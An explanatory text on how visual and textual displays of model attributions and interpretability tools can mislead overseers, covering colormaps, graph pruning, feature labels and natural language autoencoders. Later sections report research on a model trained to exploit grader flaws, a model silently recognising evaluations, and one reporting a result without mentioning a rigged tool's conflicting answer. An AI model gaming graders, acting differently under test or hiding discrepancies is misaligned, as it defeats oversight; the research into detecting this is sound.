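Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) report in *The misuse of colour in science communication* that jet, a common rainbow colormap, can make a value look higher or lower than it is by more than 7% of the data's range. Kovesi (2016) warns in *How to Design Good Colour Maps* that colormaps commonly have flat spots, where the colour barely changes, and that these can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data's range.

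#### When most of the scores are small

A flat spot matters most if the scores fall inside it. Duan and colleagues point out that what a viewer sees depends on the colormap and the data together. For a map with one score $f(x)$ at each position $x$, the chain rule gives:

$$\text{visible change at }x=v\big(f(x)\big)\times\|\nabla f(x)\|$$

The visible change between neighbouring pixels is the colormap's speed at that score (how much the visible colour changes per unit of score) multiplied by how quickly the score changes between pixels. A colormap's average speed is therefore a poor guide to how it will display a map whose scores mostly fall in one part of the range. When Duan and colleagues ranked colormaps for such skewed data, the order differed substantially from a ranking that ignored the data.

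Attribution maps are often very skewed. In Sundararajan and colleagues' fireboat image, a quarter of the positive attribution comes from pixels that score less than about 4% of the maximum. Without clipping, a colormap whose bottom tenth looks like a single colour would hide all of it. Two people using different but equally reasonable colormaps could therefore disagree about whether the model used the right-hand side of the boat.

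One remedy is to stretch the colormap where the scores are crowded. Crameri and colleagues advise against altering a well-designed colormap, because stretching part of it is like spacing the tick marks on an axis unevenly. But an uneven axis can be useful, as with a logarithmic scale, if the reader knows about it. It is safer to leave the colormap alone, transform the scores by a stated formula and label the colour bar with the original values.

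### Sequential and diverging colormaps

A sequential colormap runs from light to dark, or the reverse, and suits scores that start at zero and go up. A diverging colormap has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side, and suits scores whose sign matters.

Using a diverging colormap to keep the sign of each score makes fine detail harder to see. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* shows the same pattern of increasingly fine stripes in three colormaps, and the finest stripes are easier to see in the sequential one than in the rainbow or diverging one. In a diverging colormap, strong positive and strong negative scores can have similar lightness, so only hue separates them. The problem is worst in raw gradient maps, where positive and negative pixels often alternate. A developer can show both a signed map for the direction of the evidence and a sequential map of absolute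 values for its fine structure.

A diverging colormap also needs its neutral colour at zero. Zennit's default scaling can break this rule for signed scores, and it causes a different error if a developer drops the signs but keeps the diverging colours. The strip's absolute scores run from 0 to 5, so white falls at 2.5 and seven of the ten pixels turn blue. The four pixels that score zero get the deepest blue, and a viewer would take them for the strongest evidence against the label. Scaling positive and negative scores separately keeps white at zero, but it makes the blue of pixel 5, which scores −2, as deep as the red of the tag, which scores 5.

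Even with correct centring, the two sides may not look equally strong. By the distance formula, the pure blue in Zennit's default colours is about 150 units from white and the pure red about 115, so a tag that scored −5 would stand out more than one that scored 5.

### The evidence against rainbows, and a defence

Warnings about rainbow colormaps took a long time to have much effect. Borland and Taylor examined papers from a leading visualization conference between 2001 and 2005 and found a rainbow in 51% of those that used colour to show numerical data. It was also the default in eight of the nine software packages they checked. Some fields have since moved away from it, and the perceptually uniform colormap viridis is now the default in Python's scientific software.

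An experiment on heart disease shows how much the choice of colours can matter. *Harvard Gazette's A better view of heart disease (2011)* reports that a new display of the coronary arteries raised diagnostic accuracy from 39% to 91%. The old display was a three-dimensional model in rainbow colours and the new one was a flat diagram in red, white and black, so that gain can't be credited to colour alone. The experiment also tested the other two combinations. Its 21 medical students looked for stretches of artery where flowing blood exerts little drag on the wall, a warning sign of disease. Students found about 82% more of these stretches with the red-and-black colours than with the rainbow on the three-dimensional model, and about 47% more on the flat diagram.

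Colour alone therefore made a large difference, although each colour group had only about ten students. The new colour scheme also used red only for the dangerous stretches, so some of the improvement may have come from highlighting a target that the designers knew in advance. Designers can't do that for an overseer who is looking for an unknown shortcut. Familiarity did not predict performance. All but one of the people interviewed before the experiment had liked the rainbow best.

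*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad (2023)* argues that avoiding rainbows has become dogma and that their advantages deserve more study. Scientists keep using them to pick out specific values and see overall patterns, and a designer can smooth out the erratic lightness of the classic versions. Placing particular hues at important values creates a "color ruler" (the paper's term). If green always meant a score of 2, for example, a viewer could find every pixel with that score without comparing shades.

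Other research partly supports this defence. Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, review studies in which people read specific quantities better when hue varied than when only lightness did. One study suggested that colormaps with several hues and uneven lightness might be best for perceiving spatial patterns. Crameri and colleagues, by contrast, reject every rainbow colormap whose colours are similarly bright.

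The disagreement is partly about what the colours are used for. Someone checking whether a tag's score exceeds a fixed limit could read the value from a scale of distinct colours, and Borland and Taylor themselves approve of deliberate, evenly spaced colour bands. But to find where the model's evidence is strongest, a reader needs colours whose order is visible at a glance, which an ordinary rainbow does not provide.

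### What viewers expect a colour to mean

People have expectations about a colormap before they look at the legend. In Schloss and colleagues' first experiment, 30 people saw grids of coloured squares representing sightings of imaginary animals, and said whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. Each person completed 1,600 trials, half with a legend in which darker meant more sightings and half with one in which lighter did.

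Accuracy was 97%, but people answered faster when darker colours represented larger amounts. For two of the colour scales, both running through warm colours, this held on white and black backgrounds, but for a grey scale it held only on white. Schloss and colleagues explain that shades of grey on a black background look like a white layer of varying opacity, and people expect the more opaque parts to represent larger amounts. That expectation conflicts with the darker-is-more one on black, but agrees with it on white, where darker parts also look more opaque. A second experiment with another 30 people, using scales that blended into a black, white or blue background, also found evidence for the effect of opacity.

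Unlike those grids, heat maps have concentrated bright or dark spots, so viewers might assume that the centre of a spot is the peak. Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020), in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, with 60 people, the expectation that darker means more was as strong as ever, and there was no sign that people took the spots themselves to mean larger values. People did so only when spots reliably marked the larger values and stood out strongly. Even then, they read dark spots faster than light ones.

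These experiments measured speed, and participants could always check a legend. Earlier studies without legends found that people took darker areas to mean more. Attribution software doesn't follow one convention. Zennit's "hot" colormap runs from black through red and yellow to white, and its "wred" colormap runs from white to red, so a large score is the lightest colour in one and the darkest in the other. On a white page without a legend, a reader could mistake the unimportant black areas of a "hot" map for the important ones.

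### Laying the map over the image

An overlay mixes two colours at every pixel. If $M$ is the heat map's colour, $I$ is the image's colour and $\alpha$ is the opacity of the heat map, the screen shows:

$$C=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)I$$

The colour a viewer sees in an overlay depends on the underlying image as well as the score. Suppose two areas of an X-ray have the same high score, the colormap shows that score as pure red, and the overlay's opacity is 50%. The overlay will look dark red over a black area of lung and pale pink over a white hospital tag. A viewer who takes darker colours to mean higher scores will underestimate the tag's score.

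The pink is also less saturated, which may add to the error. *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias* (Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss, 2026) found that people expect more saturated colours to represent larger amounts, and that differences in apparent opacity affect expectations even without large differences in lightness. An overlay can therefore make a shortcut look weaker just because the shortcut is white. Neither the dark red nor the pink matches the pure red on an ordinary colour bar.

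An overlay with constant opacity also tints the parts of the image that contributed nothing if zero has a colour. With a rainbow colour map, these parts turn blue, which makes the anatomy harder to see. The software can instead make zero transparent and increase the opacity with the size of the score, as in the transparent thresholding that Taylor and colleagues recommend. This matches the expectation that more opaque areas have larger scores, but opacity must then follow the score by a stated rule.

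Borland and Taylor describe a similar conflict for colours on three-dimensional surfaces. People use lightness to perceive shape, so a colormap that varies in lightness makes the shape harder to see. For these surfaces, Borland and Taylor recommend colours of equal lightness, such as a scale from grey to red. The same reasoning applies to an overlay on an X-ray, where lightness shows the anatomy. But a colormap of equal lightness shows fine detail in the attribution poorly, so no single overlay can show both the anatomy and the attribution well.

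The simplest answer is to show the original image, the heat map alone and the overlay side by side. A slider that uncovers one image beneath another, like the one in the spinal X-ray study described below, lets the viewer compare the two in the same position.

### The colour bar

Crameri and colleagues compare a figure without a colour bar to a graph without axis labels. They note that the bar is often lost when an image is cropped or reproduced. Viewers must then rely on the expectations described above, which may be wrong for that colormap.

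A colour bar should show the original scores, not just "low" and "high", and should mark zero and any limit beyond which the colour stops changing. For an overlay, the developer can draw the bar twice at the overlay's opacity, once over black and once over white, so that viewers can recognise the same red when it looks dark over black and pink over white.

People may not be able to read exact values even from an accurate colour bar. Borland and Taylor report that a grey patch's surroundings can change how light it looks, causing errors of up to 20% of the scale. Printing the scores of the most important regions avoids this problem.

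The bar also needs to match the final colours, because some software lets users change them after the scores have been processed. Zennit can store a heat map as numbers with a separate palette, and its "level" setting compresses or stretches that palette. Its guide suggests a level of 2 for highlighting high values in print. On the strip, with zero in the middle, this would give full red to every score of 2.5 or more. Pixels 4, 6 and 10 would look identical, as if someone had clipped the scores, although the stored numbers would be unchanged. Because the palette is separate, an overseer with the original file can also replace it to see the map in other colours, which isn't possible with a screenshot.

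### Two experiments with model explanations

In the main experiments so far, people viewed displays of heart arteries or of sightings of invented animals. Two other studies tested colours on people viewing explanations of image networks.

For *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) recruited 455 people online. Each person viewed 16 images with heat maps, decided whether the AI's prediction was correct, and rated their confidence and effort. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Everyone saw three colormaps: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red map called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed to look nearly the same to people with and without red–green colour blindness.

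Mean accuracy was 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but mean confidence was 73%. Participants gave one of the two possible answers almost as often when it was wrong (66.8% of cases) as when it was right (69.6%). Every participant saw heat maps, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

It also cannot show which colormap works best. Labarta and colleagues write that accuracy did not differ significantly between colormaps, but the tests they published compare the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment with the 377 who did not, separately for each colormap. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly with any of the three colormaps, but the participants with impairments were less confident and found the task harder with all of them.

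The gap in how efficient the task felt was smallest with the blue-white-red colormap (0.25, where 0 means no difference), larger with Cividis (0.52) and largest with Coolwarm (0.69). Surprisingly, an accessible colormap did not have the smallest gap, but nobody tested whether these three numbers differ by more than chance. The results table gives the same group sizes for every colormap, yet some of the larger gaps have weaker statistical evidence than smaller ones. If fewer people contributed to the Cividis and Coolwarm results, that would explain this, so the comparison needs caution.

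Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) compared two colour schemes directly in *Evidence-based XAI*. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays with help from a network and its Grad-CAM maps. One group saw the usual red-blue scheme. The other saw "semantic" colours, in which the whole map was red if the network predicted a fracture and blue if it did not, with stronger colour for more important areas. A physician in an earlier study had suggested that the usual colours were unhelpful because they did not show the network's prediction.

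Accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower with the semantic colours, and 9.7 points lower among clinicians with no more than about five years' experience. Among more experienced clinicians, the difference was 4.1 points and not statistically significant. Famiglini and colleagues think that familiarity with the usual scheme explains the result. Blue plausibly caused confusion, because it commonly marks unimportant areas in a heat map, whereas here a strong blue marked the evidence for a healthy spine.

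However, the group with the usual colours received the network's verdict in writing, while the other group had to infer it from the colour of the map. The written verdict may have helped more than the colours did. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to give both groups the verdict in writing.

The numbers are also less certain than they look. If the groups were equal in size, each gave 144 diagnoses, so a gap of 4.9 points is about seven answers, which chance differences in skill between two groups of eight could easily produce. The researchers calculated statistical significance by repeatedly drawing samples of 100 from the 16 accuracy scores, which makes a small study look more precise than it is. For the half of the maps from an earlier layer of the network, the observed gap was 8.3 points, outside the study's own 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 9.6 points.

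The gap for the other half of the maps was 5.6 points, so both halves have a larger gap than the overall figure of 4.9. This is odd because each half had nine X-rays and the same clinicians read them all. A simple average would be about 7 points. The study gives a reason to test new colour schemes before using them, but its figures are too uncertain to show which scheme is better. It also measured diagnoses of patients, not whether anyone could spot a faulty network.

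### A procedure for choosing a colormap

The choice should begin with what the numbers mean.

| Data | Colormap | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from zero upwards | Sequential, with lightness changing steadily in one direction | Grad-CAM, absolute values |
| Scores with a meaningful sign | Diverging, with the neutral colour at zero and the same scale on both sides | Integrated Gradients |
| Categories without an order | Clearly different colours | Names of segments or concepts |
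| Values that viewers must read off | A few labelled bands of equal width | Checking scores against a limit |

A developer can then test the colormap before applying it to any image that an overseer will see:

1. Draw a strip whose values rise steadily from the lowest score to the highest. It should look like a smooth change, without bands or flat stretches.
2. Mark the part of the strip where most of the attribution lies. If it takes up only a sliver, transform the scores and put the original values on the colour bar.
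3. View the strip in grey and in a simulation of colour blindness. Crameri and colleagues estimate that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have some form of colour-vision deficiency, and red and green of similar lightness are the commonest trap. The two ends of a diverging colormap may look alike in grey, so a display that people will print needs plus and minus signs as well.
4. On a light background, give larger scores the darker colours. On a dark background, where expectations can conflict, state the direction beside the image.
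5. For an overlay, place the same high score over the lightest and darkest parts of the image. If the two look different, put the heat map next to the image as well as on top of it.
6. Use the same colormap, limits and opacity for every model under comparison, and attach the colour bar to the image file so that cropping is less likely to remove it.

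## Simplifying the internals of language models for display

Displays of a language model's internals usually consist of boxes, arrows, labels and sentences rather than colours over an image, but somebody still has to decide what to hide, what to merge and how to label the result.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through many layers to predict the next token. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's information separately. An MLP's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activity as a combination of features, which are patterns that often correspond to one recognisable idea, such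 as "Michael Jordan" or "the sum ends in 5".

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a graph that traces a single answer back through such features. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one of their examples, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens and some error nodes. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength:

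$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the connection's weight. The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph divides that input among its sources much as Integrated Gradients divides an output among pixels.

Features only approximate what the MLPs do. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers ran the small model with features in place of its MLPs, it chose the same next token as the original on only about half of their test prompts. For the graph of a single prompt, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed. The output then matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features explain the answer. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so anyone tracing the answer backwards has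 to stop on reaching one.

#### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes and arrows that matter least. It first takes the absolute value of every arrow (or sets the negative ones to zero) and rescales the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\bar A$ is the table of rescaled arrows, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is:

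$$B=\bar A+\bar A^2+\bar A^3+\cdots=(I-\bar A)^{-1}-I$$

In thresholding, the software keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the answer. The step is cosmetic because the software doesn't run the model again.

Consider a graph with two words, two features and one error node:

| Node | Feeds into | Arrow | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | Answer | 3 | 75% |
| Feature G | Answer | −1 | 25% |
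| Word 1 | Feature F | 2 | 37.5% |
| Error node | Feature F | 2 | 37.5% |
| Word 2 | Feature G | 1 | 25% |

Word 1 supplies half of F's input, and F supplies three quarters of the answer's input, so word 1's influence on the answer is ½ × 75% = 37.5%.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is explained. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from words instead of error nodes, here 37.5% + 25% = 62.5%. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The answer and G get no input from error nodes, and F gets half of its input from them, so the score is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1)/2 = 81%. One of the real graphs has similar scores, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. If a caption gave only the completeness score, readers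 would not learn that more than a third of the influence comes from error nodes, which the graph does not explain.

If the software prunes G, the weaker feature, it removes the only evidence against the answer. It also removes word 2, which acts only through G. The researchers count pruned nodes as errors, so the replacement score falls to 37.5%.

For a real prompt, another made-up acronym, they published the effect of four pruning thresholds:

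| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness serves the same purpose here as coverage does for a heat map. The researchers report that pruning can generally remove nine tenths of the nodes while reducing completeness by only about 20%. An overseer should still ask what the missing part consists of. A shortcut that works through one strong feature would survive the default threshold, but one that works through dozens of weak features could disappear, like the faint scanner texture on the strip.

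#### Grouping and naming

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Most readers see much simpler diagrams because researchers have grouped the features into named boxes called supernodes. For example, three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts share a box because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym.

This is region redistribution done by a person instead of a segmenter. The researchers tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. They group by whichever property matters for their claim about the mechanism, which is sensible for explaining a finding they have already tested. But the boundaries then depend on the conclusion, and someone with a different theory could draw different boxes from the same graph.

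The names can also hide what the features in a box respond to. In a graph of how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one box contains features for Michael Jordan, features for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if part of what they respond to is relevant. They disclose this, but a reader who sees only the name of the box would not guess it.

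There is no published figure for this last simplification. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the answer their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem". They suggest that future software could find these parts automatically by looking for features that are active in every prompt of a family. That would work well for arithmetic, but in a set of safety tests, a feature for "this is a test" might also be active in every prompt, so the software might class it as boring even though an overseer would badly want to see it.

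#### What the graph never contained

Some gaps come from the method, so pruning less would not fill them. The original graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. In the acronym graph, for example, "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, so a reader who concluded that it didn't matter could be wrong. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

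The features can also make a process look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an older type of feature that covers one layer gives a path of seven Copenhagen features. The newer type, which can write to many layers, collapses that path into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the shorter path misrepresents the original model if that model really builds up the idea step by step.

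Researchers also choose which graphs to publish. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website of notes on AI research, the method yields a satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. Readers who see a few clear examples may therefore overestimate how well it works on their own prompts.

#### The case for simplifying

Despite all these worries, graphs need pruning because nobody can read an unpruned one. A published graph with millions of arrows would be complete but useless, like the proportional heat map of the fireboat that came out mostly black. Ameisen and colleagues also observe that a small part of the graph typically contains most of the significant paths to the answer, so pruning can usually reveal something real.

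That reply is correct, and the question then is what the developer reports about the simplification. Ameisen and colleagues set a fairly good example by publishing interactive versions of their graphs, with scores for several thresholds. A static diagram could include a grey box for everything left out, labelled with the omitted parts' share of the influence. This would do roughly what transparent thresholding does for faint scores.

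They also test their diagrams by intervening on the model. In one test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the prompt is "36+59=" and the diagram has separate paths for the size of the sum and its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the rough size did not. A final 8 is what 9 + 9 would produce, but they warn against reading too much into that, because suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts.

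The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but they still need to be tested. Predictions also become less accurate over longer stretches of the network, because small differences between the model and its feature-based copy compound from layer to layer.

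### Feature pages and their labels

The names in these graphs come from feature pages. A typical page lists the output tokens that a feature promotes most and the passages on which it was most active, with the words that activated it highlighted. Someone reads the passages, decides what they have in common and writes a short label.

A page that lists only the passages with the highest activations applies a severe threshold. Suppose a feature is active in 100 passages. Ten are about hospitals and have an activation of 10, while the other ninety are about various subjects and have an activation of 2. If the page shows only the first ten, a reader would naturally label the feature "hospitals". That label covers only 10% of the passages and 36% (100/280) of the total activation.

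Ameisen and colleagues note that a feature's weak activations often mix several meanings. Strong activations are easier to interpret, so a page that shows only the top examples makes a feature look cleaner than it usually is. Their own pages partly avoid this problem by adding examples from the whole range of activations, from the maximum down to zero.

A label uses one phrase to cover everything a feature does, much as region redistribution gives a whole organ one score. It doesn't distinguish the feature's strong uses from its weak ones, so a graph shows the same label whether the feature was at full strength or barely active.

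Because nobody can label millions of features by hand, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents open-source software in which a language model writes the labels, along with five techniques for scoring them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They did not publish an error rate for either, though they report that even imperfect labels helped them find structure in the graphs. Relying on imperfect labels is reasonable in research, where a wrong label wastes some time. But an auditor who searches a graph for the word "deception" and finds nothing needs to know how often labels omit a feature's other uses.

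*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, summarises more recent work on ordinary neurons by the interpretability company Goodfire, with encouraging results about how much researchers can safely discard. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, most neurons had a single identifiable role, and machine-written descriptions could be used to predict when they would be active. But the 2.9% is an average over a body of text, so a model could lose all the neurons behind a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand prompts without the figure changing noticeably.

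### Turning activations into sentences

Some tools skip graphs and labels and translate the activations directly into words. The simplest produce a list of single words for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool of this kind, the J++ lens. It revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. It also filters out "spurious" words after computing the list. This filter is another threshold, and an overseer may want to see the words it removed, because an unexpected word can be noise or a sign of a problem.

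Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and produced whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer takes the activations at one token and writes a description of them.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the activations.
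3. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activations are close to the originals.

As Anthropic explains in its introduction to the tool, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly. They use successful reconstruction as a stand-in for accuracy. If $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat h$ the recreated one and $\bar h$ the average over many texts, the measure is the fraction of variance explained:

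$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

The trained NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing from the text. A high FVE also does not mean the descriptions are true. They made false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training while the FVE rose.

How the text looks doesn't show how informative it is either. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbalizer to write by showing it summaries from another Claude model, in short paragraphs with bold headings, and it kept that style. The headings come from these examples, though a reader might mistake them for the structure of the model's thoughts. During the main training, the writing got worse, and so less plausible, while the descriptions did better on tests of their content.

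#### Tidying the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how editing the descriptions affects the FVE. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced it only slightly, but removing contradictory statements or condensing the text to two or three sentences reduced it substantially. They ran this test to look for hidden codes, but it also measures the effect of cosmetic post-processing on text. The results suggest that a clean summary in an audit report can lose much of what the tool recovered.

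To cope with false details, they advise reading for themes and putting more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which works like smoothing. The evidence supports this, since claims about themes and recurring claims were more often true across many texts. In one example, the tool correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

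However, the rule can erase a small but important detail. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, and an attribution graph confirmed that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An overseer who kept only recurring themes might have missed the reference to deception.

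One of their charts shows how often the descriptions mention a foreign language before the model unexpectedly replies in it. Each line is smoothed with a Gaussian-weighted average over 5% of the conversation. The caption gives this width, so readers can tell that a rise that looks gradual may have been sudden.

Another result depends on a rule that works like max pooling. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately recognised that it was in a test, researchers examined descriptions of 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if even one description mentioned a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The rule is sensitive, but errors accumulate across the 50 descriptions. If the tool wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of conversations in which the model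 did not suspect a test. When the researchers checked 50 ordinary coding sessions, the rule flagged two, both about designing tests. They advise using the rates only for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes anything.

#### Where the words come from

A verbalizer can add knowledge of its own, just as a segmenter can draw a dog's outline that the network never used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed flaws in the systems that grade models' answers. Those researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though its own training text did not include these documents.

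With the NLA, automated auditors could find the root cause of the behaviour without access to the model's training data, while a standard feature-based tool did not help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained some information about the study. The name could have come from the activations or from what the verbalizer had already learned. Either source would reveal that the model had learned about the study, but an overseer would need to know which it was to tell whether the model's activations represented the study when it gave a particular answer.

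Researchers can test a description by editing it. When the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line then ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, although the failures show that the match is imprecise.

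Related tools answer questions about activations, a task that *LatentQA* introduced. Questions let an overseer look for a specific problem, but they also suggest answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of the questions changed their tools' scores by up to 10% in either direction, and that the tools produced confident, false explanations that were harder to recognise as false than the NLA's.

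#### How far their makers trust them

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work with results in 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

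That is a sensible division of labour, since people can investigate the alarms a monitor raises. A description needs stronger support if it is used as evidence that a model is safe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes that developers report how often a tool's checkable claims are false, and treat that rate as the minimum error rate for its uncheckable claims about the model's thinking. In an audit, it would also require a description to pass an intervention test before auditors record it.

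### How readers respond to fluent text

Sentences are appealing as a display partly because they need no legend, but they may also be harder to doubt than a heat map. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an AI's mistakes with different kinds of help. The explanations were the AI's written reasons for its answers, not translated activations, so the results apply to interpretability tools only by analogy.

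In the main experiment on visual puzzles, 100 students each solved ten problems. Those who had help saw six correct and four incorrect AI answers. The 20 students who also read a fluent explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). The 20 who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer did so in 30 of 80 cases (37.5%).

The gap is large, but the overall difference between the four kinds of AI help was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. In an earlier experiment, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. The explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8% compared with 49.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. *Enhancing Understanding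 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such effect on confidence. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.78 with one about the AI's uncertainty, and 5.70 with one that justified the AI's verdict.

Cohen and colleagues got the opposite result with logic questions from a law school admission test. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when shown a fluent explanation and 35.0% when shown probabilities, and here the differences between conditions were statistically significant (p < .001). The same model produced both the explanations and the probabilities, which makes the comparison cleaner. However, it was often very confident in its wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

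Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, but their experiments can't separate this from the other differences. How easily readers can check the text may also matter. Someone answering a logic question can compare each step of the explanation with the question and notice where it fails. An overseer can check an NLA's claims about the prompt in the same way, but not a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

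## What people conclude from a processed map

The ten-pixel strip shows what a display hides. To learn what viewers conclude from a display, researchers have to show it to people and record their judgements, and few have done so while changing only the processing.

### Judging whether a map fits an object

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), 90 participants judged whether Grad-CAM maps fitted the objects in photographs. Thirty saw every map as a binary mask, which shows only the area above a cut-off. Thirty saw contours, lines joining points with equal scores, and thirty saw heat maps.

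Each person completed 60 trials. A trial showed one photograph with nine displays of the same attribution map, and the person selected every display that faithfully captured the object, or none. For masks and contours, the nine displays had different cut-offs. For heat maps, they had different lower and upper limits, $p_0$ and $p_1$, which turn a score $a$ into a position $v$ on the colormap:

$$v=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{a-p_0}{p_1-p_0}\right)\right)$$

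The formula clips the scores at both limits.

To measure how well a map really fitted, the researchers used intersection over union. If $S$ is the set of pixels that score above the middle of the map's range and $G$ is the set of pixels on the object, it is:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

A value of 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap. For each extra 0.1 of overlap, the number of displays people accepted, out of nine, rose by 0.853 for contours, 0.796 for heat maps and 0.436 for masks. Contours and heat maps did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues think people used the lines and shading to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask shows as strongly as everything else.

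People also accepted maps that spilled over the object more often than maps that missed most of it. Maps that spilled over covered at least three quarters of the object, but no more than a quarter of the highlighted area was on it. Maps that missed most of the object covered no more than a quarter of it, with at least three quarters of the highlighted area on it. People accepted an average of 3.59 displays of the first kind and 2.41 of the second, although they had been told to check that the highlighting stayed mostly on the object. An overseer who accepts maps that spill over could miss a shortcut, because a model that uses both an object and a tag beside it would produce such a map.

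Near-binary maps, in which most scores are close to the top or bottom of the range, also drew more agreement. The researchers think this is because a near-binary map looks much the same at every cut-off, so if one of its nine displays fits the object, most of them do. The result need not mean that people find crisp maps more convincing. Turning a graded map into a mask, the most extreme way to sharpen it, did not increase agreement.

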